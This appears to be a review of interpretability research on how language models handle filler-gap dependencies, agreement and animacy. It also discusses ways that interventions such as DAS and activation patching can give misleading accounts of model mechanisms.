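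Kumon and Yanaka checked whether the heads matter outside their own test sentences by multiplying the heads' outputs by 1.5 or 2 and testing the model on BLiMP. Accuracy rose or stayed the same on every filler-gap test set. These sets included sentences with missing subjects, although the researchers had found the heads using only sentences with missing objects.

Amplifying the three heads also improved accuracy on other phenomena, including island restrictions, quantifiers and subject-verb agreement across intervening nouns. Kumon and Yanaka therefore think the heads may track structural links between distant words in general. Accuracy on negative polarity items also rose, even though patching had found no common pathway for them. The name "filler-gap heads" is therefore probably too narrow.

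### Does DAS overfit?

DAS has to be trained, so it may learn something specific to its training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka tested this on new sentences with different words and templates. The directions DAS learned from the residual stream and from whole attention blocks did not generalise to them. Activation patching identified much the same important components on the old and new sentences. When Kumon and Yanaka applied DAS to individual heads, its results were closer to patching's, though its scores were still lower on the new sentences.

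This comparison is a harder test for DAS than for patching. In patching, each new sentence's partner supplies the replacement activation. DAS must reuse a direction learned from the old words, so it can fail on new words even if the relevant heads are the same. Patching therefore generalises well as a way to locate components, but its success does not show that those components represent fillers in the same way for all words.

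Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, ran a related check on directions they transferred between languages. They kept the sentences the same and changed only the possible next words, for example from "is" and "are" to "has" and "have". For subject-verb agreement, transfer was still consistently better than on a control with unrelated next words. For filler-gap sentences, where a comma replaced the full stop, transfer beat this control in every comparison, but most of the differences were not significant, which they attribute partly to having less filler-gap data. Overfitting is therefore a more serious worry for the filler-gap results than for the agreement results.

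This worry does not overturn the main result of the 2025 study by Boguraev and colleagues. A direction too specific to its training sentences should transfer badly to other constructions, but theirs transferred well. Overfitting to the next words could have inflated the scores, though their control with the same next words makes this less likely. Overfitting could more easily have exaggerated the differences they found, including the effect of animacy, because those differences depend on transfer being weaker between some sentences than others.

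Both studies conclude that the seven constructions share mechanisms in the Pythia models. Kumon and Yanaka found the same heads in all seven, while Boguraev and colleagues found that transfer between constructions was uneven. These results are compatible if the same heads carry partly different information for different constructions. To help settle this, researchers could learn a DAS direction for heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 on one construction and test it on the other six with new words.

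### When a phrase cannot move

English speakers normally can't move a phrase out of one half of a coordinated pair, which is why "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. Linguists call such structures islands. But "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, and people rate other examples anywhere in between. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, compared these ratings with the behaviour of 25 models on 33 coordinated phrases. They measured how much more strongly each model predicts a gap after "what" than after "that", and found correlations with human ratings of between 0.54 and 0.80, depending on the model.

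They then trained DAS on ordinary questions, such as "I saw what she got", in GPT-2 and two other small models, and tested the directions it found on coordinated phrases, such as "I saw what she went back and got". The directions had larger effects in phrases where the model accepted the gap more readily. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models use their ordinary filler-gap mechanism for coordinated phrases and block it to varying degrees.

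Part of this correlation follows from their measure of acceptance, which is the total change in the logit difference when "what" replaces "that". This change equals the log odds ratio one would get by swapping the model's entire final state. If a direction carried a fixed share of that total, its effect would therefore correlate perfectly with acceptance. The experiment shows that the ordinary direction has an effect in acceptable phrases, but it gives less evidence about whether something blocks the mechanism in unacceptable ones.

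In another experiment, they tested blocking more directly by training DAS to swap between phrases with acceptable and unacceptable gaps, using eight of each and holding out two of each for testing. Taking the value along the learned direction from an acceptable phrase and inserting it into an unacceptable one made the models predict a gap there, including in the held-out phrases. The position of other phrases along this direction also correlated with how strongly the models predicted a gap in them.

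It is less clear what the direction represents. Acceptable phrases often begin with an intransitive verb, such as "looked" or "went". A simple classifier given only context-free word vectors for the first verb and its complement correctly sorted all 16 phrases. Boguraev and Mahowald say they can't rule out that the direction reflects such surface differences. They also projected passages from books onto the direction in GPT-2. The word "and" fell near the acceptable end when it joined related actions ("crept up and stolen") and near the unacceptable end when it joined things in a list ("meat and bread"). They suggest the model treats these two uses almost as different words, which experiments with people could test.

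### Models trained on child-scale data

The Pythia models learned from far more text than any child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, therefore applied DAS to a model with GPT-2 small's architecture trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by age 12. They compared questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalization, which is almost absent from it. The table shows the average log odds ratio after 100 million words of training, using the best layer at each position.

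| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The directions transferred both ways, but they worked better on the construction they came from. Desai and Nair had expected more transfer from frequent questions to rare topicalization, but found more in the other direction. This difference disappeared in later versions of the model with more training. Matching animacy raised the score by 0.67 on average, so the effect also occurs in a model with much less training data. But the effect is small compared with the scores in the table, and the same doubt about shared words applies to it.

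The score was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens of training, about 3 after 10 million, and above 8 only after roughly 50 million. Ten million tokens corresponds to the language input of a child between 2 and 5, but some studies find that children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies at 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that models need far more data than children do, and that theories of language learning must include built-in biases specific to language.

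The results support the claim about data better than the claim about built-in biases, because the model also lacks the speech, sights and social interaction that children learn from. A low score can also mean that the model is bad at predicting the next word. If it hardly distinguishes a full stop from "him" in either sentence of a pair, swapping its internal states can't make much difference, whether or not its representations are shared. Dividing each score by the effect of a full patch would help separate poor prediction from a lack of shared representations.

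### Agreement in English

Researchers studied this question for subject-verb agreement before filler-gap dependencies. In 2021, Finlayson and colleagues found that language models used two mechanisms for agreement, depending on sentence structure. They also found that the models used similar sets of neurons for sentences with similar structures.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, testing seven models of up to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 phenomena in BLiMP. They defined a unit as one number in the residual stream after a given layer. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activation at the last word differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they split the sentences for one phenomenon in half and selected units from each half, the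 two sets overlapped by 63 to 95%, compared with 1% for random sets.

Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on the same phenomenon by 7.61 percentage points on average, while ablating random units lowered it by 1.68 points. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B but only 0.76 points in DeepSeek 7B, so the evidence that the units matter is much stronger for some models than for others.

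Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different types of agreement share units. They compared agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books"), between subjects and verbs, and between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. The overlap between these types was 15 to 23%, compared with 6 to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, which is evidence against a general set of syntax units in these models. Within some of BLiMP's other categories, such as quantifiers, the phenomena overlapped very little.

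It is less certain how specific the shared units are to agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced a noun or verb in sentences to make them odd in meaning but still grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%, not far below the 15 to 23% overlap between types of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to unexpected words in general.

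They describe their evidence as mainly correlational. The ablations show that the units found for a phenomenon affect that phenomenon, but the comparison between phenomena only counts the units they share. A causal test of sharing would remove the units for subject-verb agreement and check whether accuracy on "herself" and "themselves" falls more than accuracy on unrelated phenomena. Counting units could also miss sharing, because a direction like those DAS learns can be spread thinly across many units.

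### Agreement across languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar pattern in Russian and Chinese, using Gemma. Several types of agreement again formed the most coherent groups, though others did not. The units for English agreement overlapped with those for Russian agreement by 10% on average and with those for Chinese agreement by only 2%. In a larger comparison of 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. The overlap was as high as 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian, while some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, had none.

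In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across 29 languages and six models. They prompted the models directly for a verb form, using the pattern "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]". They patched each head between prompts with different pronouns, such as "I" and "she", mapped every head's effect for each language, and then correlated the maps.

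Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps. The maps were most similar when Gidi and colleagues measured the preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, rather than just the logit of the correct form. Languages such as Swedish and Chinese, whose verbs do not change in the tested contrasts, had maps that differed from these and from one another. English was in between, and its maps were closest to those of languages with more agreement when the subject was third person singular, where English verbs do change ("she speaks").

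Gidi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models share heads when two languages require the same grammatical operation. The results for languages like Spanish and Italian support this fairly well. The contrast with Swedish is weaker evidence, because changing "I" to "she" in Swedish leaves the verb the same. The model has little to correct, so most heads should have small effects, and a map of those effects may be mostly noise. Two noisy maps would differ even if the model processed the languages the same way.

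The maps also show only where heads matter. To find out what they do, Gidi and colleagues measured how each important head divided its attention among the pronoun, the infinitive and all other words. Heads shared by two languages divided their attention very similarly (0.93). High similarity is less surprising here because each profile has only three numbers and "all other words" is by far the largest in every group. A stronger test would be to insert activations from one language into another, which Gidi and colleagues did not do. Their explicit prompts may also involve different heads from those used for agreement in ordinary sentences.

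Boguraev and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test. They used 15 languages, four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, and three phenomena: subject-verb agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and filler-gap dependencies. For instance, they trained DAS on English pairs like "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are". They then used the direction it found in English to swap activations between the Italian versions, "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" and "Gli uomini vicino alla tavola", and checked whether the model changed "è" to "sono".

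Directions transferred between languages for all three phenomena in all four models. The effect was significantly larger than in the controls, which used either unrelated next words or a different phenomenon, such as testing a number direction on gender. The useful direction was at the early words in early layers and at the last words in later layers, as expected if the model carries the information forward through the sentence.

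Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar grammar, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues likewise found that such languages shared more units. Belonging to the same language family explained much less. Transfer was also stronger both to and from languages that were close to many others. The amount of training text was a weaker predictor for two of the three phenomena. These last comparisons rest on only 7 to 13 languages each.

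Grammar may not be the only cause of this pattern. Languages with similar grammar also tend to have related words and share tokens, and Boguraev and colleagues had too little data to separate these influences. But they found transfer between languages with different scripts, so shared tokens can't fully explain the pattern.

### Grammar and other abilities

In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared grammar with abilities such as reasoning and recalling facts. They found circuits for ten tasks in five models. The circuits for grammatical tasks overlapped little with those for the other tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another, so by this measure the models have no single network for grammar.

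When Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle tested how well a circuit for one task performed another, the grammatical tasks did separate from the rest. The grammatical tasks may therefore share mechanisms that counting common edges does not reveal.

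## When does a successful intervention give a wrong account of the mechanism?

A successful intervention gives a wrong account when it works by a route the model doesn't normally use, or when it misses other components that do the same job. The account can also be wrong because a different circuit or algorithm would have passed the same test. Researchers have found examples of these problems in language models, several of them in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where a model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence.

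### Dormant pathways

DAS looks for a direction in activation space along which swapping two runs' values changes the output as expected. The two prompts must have different values along this direction, and changing the value must affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can meet these two conditions by combining two unrelated parts. The disconnected part differs between the prompts but affects nothing later in the model, while the dormant part could affect the output but has the same value in both prompts.

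They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. The value h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ does the copying. Now take the direction a = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂, and patch along it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1:

new h = (1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) a = (3, 2, 1)

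output = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The output is the same as if h₃ had been patched, but h₃ hasn't changed. The difference in h₁, which the network doesn't use to compute its output, has switched on h₂, which is always 0 in normal runs.

MLPs in transformers offer many ways for a successful intervention to give a wrong account of the mechanism. An MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values and then compresses them to 768 numbers for the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the MLP's output.

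To test whether DAS finds such directions in practice, Makelov and colleagues looked for information about the order of the two names in IOI sentences. Wang and colleagues had traced this information to attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction on that MLP and another on the residual stream after layer 8, then patched each between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how far the logit difference between the right and the wrong name fell, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

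| What was patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

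If the MLP carried the order of the names, patching all of it should have worked at least roughly as well as patching one direction, but patching the whole MLP had no such effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the success of a direction here is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. It was also close to the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to (cosine similarity 0.78, where 1 means the same direction). Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer in general, because everything earlier layers pass on at a given position has to go through it. The studies that investigated filler-gap dependencies with DAS on the residual stream are therefore less exposed to this problem than a study of MLP activations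 would be.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, got much the same accuracies for the MLP and the residual stream but object to calling the MLP result an illusion. They see it as a fact about how the network's representations are arranged. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because it would reject h₃ in the tiny network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect.

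This result depends on the length of the remainder. Rescaling it to length 1 first makes the output 5 again. But the same is true of the misleading direction, since only one direction in this network affects the output and both remainders lie along it. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the test works in GPT-2. The comparison with patching the whole MLP doesn't involve this split and is the better evidence.

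Wu and colleagues also regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that a large fall in logit difference can mean very little, because a drop from 50.5% to 50.25% in the probability of the right name counts as a fall of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that models often split a job between components, and three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. On either view, the MLP direction is not good evidence that layer 8's MLP tracks the order of the names.

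### Joining unrelated features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with grammatical agreement. It considers the false rule that English verbs agree with the gender of their subject, so that "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A model that has learned English doesn't follow this rule. But it may have one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that determines the verb form. DAS can combine the two, so an intervention can appear to support the false rule.

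In a made-up example, the first number in a vector is −3 for a man and +3 for a woman, and the second is −1 if the verb should be "is" and +1 if it should be "are". A sentence about a man and a sentence about a woman, both needing "is", have the vectors (−3, −1) and (3, −1). Patching from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0, 2), so the model now predicts "are". This makes it look as if the model computed the verb's number from the noun's gender.

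Unlike in Makelov and colleagues' example, the model routinely uses the direction that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found such "parasite features" in real models, for agreement and for adding two-digit numbers. They used linear maps slightly more flexible than the rotations in ordinary DAS, so the experiments don't show how often standard DAS finds such features, though their theoretical argument also covers rotations. Two of Sutter's coauthors, Boguraev and Mahowald, had earlier used DAS to study filler-gap dependencies.

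One safeguard would be to train DAS on a false rule as well as the true one. If DAS can make the model produce "are" for "woman" almost as reliably as for "keys", its success with "keys" is weak evidence about how the model handles agreement. Boguraev and colleagues' multilingual study took a direction trained on number and tested it on gender. Training on a false rule is a stricter control because it gives DAS the chance to learn that rule.

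### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that a model stores each property along straight directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if one drops this assumption and allows any reversible map between activations and an algorithm's variables, every network matches every algorithm under fairly mild conditions. Two of the conditions are that each layer's state still identifies the whole input and that, for any given output, each layer has some state that can produce it. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can itself identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select a state that leads to that output.

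One test of this used the indirect object identification (IOI) task and Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm first determines whether the names occur in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to", and then picks the name that completes the sentence. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task, but a non-linear map aligned the algorithm with all the models at 100% accuracy, even when their weights were random. In the largest model, which starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map was almost perfect at every stage of training. A linear map came close to that accuracy only when training was complete.

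The linear maps thus followed the model's real ability better. They sometimes scored higher than the model, though, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. The non-linear maps aligned poorly when none of the names in the test sentences had occurred in training.

Assuming linearity may also be reasonable for now. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly and uses causally, although some features take up several dimensions. Small networks trained on artificial tasks do have such variables. Parasite features show that linearity alone does not prevent a successful intervention from giving a wrong account of the mechanism.

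### Activations that the model never produces

Patching can put a model into a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Replacing the first coordinate of (0, 1) with that of (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. Some swaps will leave the natural region unless it is a box aligned with the axes.

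Grant and colleagues then checked three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Many claims still hold when a patched activation deviates from those of real inputs, provided the deviation doesn't affect later layers. The deviation does harm if it activates a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs. In an artificial example, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Normal A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no normal input activates the third. Grant and colleagues added the average difference between the classes to an input from class B. The network's output changed to A as intended, but only because the patch had activated the third unit. A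 deviation can also have no effect on the test prompts but change the output in a different context.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS's training objective that pulls each patched vector towards the average of natural vectors with the intended properties. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the patched vectors' deviation from natural ones without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, directions trained with this term alone also transferred better to new classes, and the size of the deviation explained 73% of the variation in how well directions transferred. They acknowledge that a smaller deviation can still activate hidden routes, and that there is no general way to tell a harmful deviation from a harmless one.

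Unnatural activations may explain why very large shifts caused errors in Ravfogel and colleagues' control sentences, and why Hanna and Mueller's changes to Gemma's features left both continuations very unlikely in one sentence type. In Punzo and colleagues' animacy circuits, every patched value comes from a real prompt. But a component may receive some inputs from the prompt with "inspected" and others from the prompt with "flooded", a mixture no single sentence produces. Researchers could report how far patched activations are from natural ones, and whether the model still gives most of its probability to sensible words.

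### Backup components and redundant causes

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so teaches it to cope with damage.

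McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLPs tend to lower the score of the most likely next word. This could hide damage too, because a late MLP may lower that score less than usual if an ablation has already made the word less likely. Some compensation may not depend on a particular component. The model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, so if an ablation makes the vector shorter, everything left in it has a larger effect on them.

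*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that this self-repair is widespread but imperfect and noisy. Ablation is therefore likely to understate a component's contribution, and a fixed correction can't account for the difference. For example, if a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and ablating it causes other components to add 1.5 more than before, the logit difference falls by only 0.5. Researchers can detect this compensation by comparing the drop with the head's direct contribution of 2, or by ablating the head while holding later components at their original values.

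Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares these backups to a philosophical example in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have. Stopping Suzy doesn't save the bottle, and the effect of Billy's throw shows up only when Suzy's is removed. The case is harder if both rocks hit at the same moment, because removing either one alone makes no difference. Similarly, two neurons in a network might each be enough to raise a third close to its maximum. Ablating them one at a time would then suggest that neither has much effect.

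Researchers have repeatedly found backups in language models, but Mueller knew of no confirmed case of the second kind in a large one. The effects of several components usually add up, so each component's effect can be detected on its own. Testing every combination of components is impossible, so Mueller recommends a greedy search over sets of them. Mueller also recommends using more varied prompts, and activating components where they are normally inactive as well as ablating them where they are active. Punzo and colleagues' search for backup animacy circuits would detect a second strong circuit, but might miss redundancy within the 20 edges they removed.

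Mueller also cautions that if A affects B and B affects the output, A may still have no effect on the output. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. It doesn't follow that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Punzo and colleagues propose a causal chain of this kind for animacy, so evidence for each link is not enough to confirm the whole chain.

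The reverse mistake is to keep only components that noticeably affect the output. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, which can continue a numbered list. An earlier circuit for this task contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it didn't show where this feature came from. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the logits, and found a sequence of earlier features that respond first to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, and then to increasing numbers. The same approach could show how Pythia builds the feature that Hanna and Mueller found for words that can end a subordinate clause.

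### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuit searches can also produce different results for the same task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat an edge's importance as an estimate from a sample of prompts and test how stable that estimate is. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three tasks, including subject-verb agreement. They resampled the prompts 100 times, paraphrased them where possible, and varied the type of corruption and the methods for estimating and averaging scores.

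The effect of a single edge varied a lot between prompts, even when measured exactly by patching every edge of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Fast approximations such as EAP and EAP-IG added more noise. The resulting circuits were unstable under nearly every kind of variation, so a slightly different dataset or setting could produce a very different circuit.

An average effect can be reliable even when the effect varies widely between prompts. If an edge has an average effect of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error over 500 prompts is only about 0.013 (0.30/√500). The ranking is less reliable near the cut-off, where edges with average effects of 0.010 and 0.012 can easily switch order, and a circuit with thousands of edges has many such pairs. A small core of edges may therefore be well established even if most of the others are not.

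Punzo and colleagues' circuits were quite stable by comparison, with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between three samples. (Overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. Two circuits of 1,000 edges that share 900 have an overlap of 0.82.) But all three samples used the same template, corruption and search method, so this check covers only one of the sources of variation that Méloux and colleagues studied. Méloux and colleagues advise resampling routinely and reporting how much the circuits differ. Researchers could then limit claims about particular edges to those that appear in nearly every run.

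More data won't always settle which account is right. Other work by Méloux, cited in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, shows that several algorithms can fit the same network. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for word copying can have different edges and still implement what seems to be one mechanism. The important question in such cases is whether the competing accounts predict different behaviour on some new input.

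### Changing a behaviour where the model doesn't compute it

According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where a model stores a fact isn't necessarily the best place to edit it. ROME, a popular editing method, can change a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower even in layers where patching suggests that the model doesn't store it.

Dormant pathways offer an explanation. ROME changes the matrix W that an MLP uses to write to the residual stream:

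W_new = W + a bᵀ

With this change, an MLP activation x produces an extra output of (b·x) a. The method sets b so that b·x is large when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and a so that the extra output leads the model to predict "Rome". This can work even if the MLP never stored "Paris".

Makelov and colleagues showed that, in many layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the MLP's activation. They scored the intervention on a scale where 0 means no change in the new answer's probability and 1 means the model is certain of it. After they removed the disconnected part of the direction, which normally has no effect, every score was below 0.001, so the intervention depended on that part.

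They also used DAS to change facts directly and got similar results. Wu and colleagues criticise that experiment, with some justification, because it trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only produce one particular answer. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to the ROME result, which concerns an existing editing method.

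If adding a vector at layer 12 makes a model prefer nouns for people, we can control the preference from that layer, but the model may normally determine it elsewhere. Kumon and Yanaka raised accuracy on filler-gap sentences by amplifying three attention heads. This would be stronger evidence about where the model handles such sentences if amplifying other heads in the same layers had less effect.

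### Heads, neurons or directions

Whether a property looks localised depends on the size of the units tested. Wu and colleagues used DAS interventions to look for the order of the names in different parts of layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and measured how often the interventions produced the predicted answer. The success rate was about 69% for the residual stream after the layer, 48% for the combined output of the attention heads, and 0% for each head separately. Heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as important, reached less than 20% together, although leaving out either of them lowered the group's success rate more than leaving out any other head.

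A single head could contain relevant information and still score 0%. For example, a head that reduced the logit difference by a third in every sentence would never change the answer. But the 0% result makes it hard to say that the model stores the order of the names in any one head.

Smaller units than heads and MLPs, such as features from sparse autoencoders, may give a clearer picture. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as these features, so a circuit needs no more neurons than features. They built a method for tracing circuits from neurons alone, which avoids training a separate autoencoder that can introduce its own errors. However, a circuit with few neurons isn't necessarily easy to interpret.

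Punzo and colleagues treated each MLP as a single unit, which makes animacy look widely distributed. Perhaps only a few dozen of the thousands of neurons in each MLP are relevant. Tracing the circuit neuron by neuron would show whether animacy is spread throughout the MLPs or concentrated in small groups of neurons within them.

Smaller units also make the problem of causal chains worse. Mueller notes that the whole residual stream after a layer is a bottleneck, so reasoning from one link to the next is safe there. But the stream is difficult to interpret because it contains all the information the model carries forward. Individual neurons and features are easier to interpret, but reasoning from one link to the next is less safe with them.

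### Checks for claims about animacy and syntax

Testing on unseen words is probably the easiest useful check, since it showed that the alignments with random networks were spurious. Makelov and colleagues tested their IOI directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that overfitting was a real concern when they trained DAS with only a few names. For animacy, this means keeping the vocabulary groups separate, as Punzo and colleagues suggest.

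A random control is useful only if it tests the relevant alternative explanation. Comparing a circuit with a random set of edges of the same size tests whether the circuit succeeds just because of its size. Running the same search on a model with random weights tests whether the method alone could have produced the result. To rule out parasite features, researchers could train DAS on an invented rule, such as that verbs like "inspected" lead to singular nouns and verbs like "flooded" to plural ones. A direction for animacy should work much better than a direction for this rule.

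Patching in both directions helps reveal redundancy, as the AND and OR circuits illustrate. If patching in a head's value from the "inspected" prompt makes the model more likely to predict people, but the reverse patch has no effect, other heads may carry the same information.

Testing a component on a new construction helps show whether it responds to the property being studied or to the sentence template. Researchers have already run such tests for filler-gap dependencies, but results for the animacy circuits have been mixed. A fairer test of those circuits would keep both animate and inanimate answers and change the grammar, for example by comparing "the inspection of the bridge by the" with "the flooding of the bridge by the".

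The most demanding check is to predict the model's mistakes. One could run the unchanged animacy circuits on the prompt pairs that the full models failed and see whether the circuits make the same mistakes. For agreement, if certain heads carry the subject's number, their behavior should predict when a model will write "The key to the cabinets are". Those heads should attend too much to "cabinets" in the sentences that go wrong, and correcting their attention should fix these errors. Because the model makes these mistakes without any intervention, an account based on a dormant pathway that only patching can activate wouldn't predict them.
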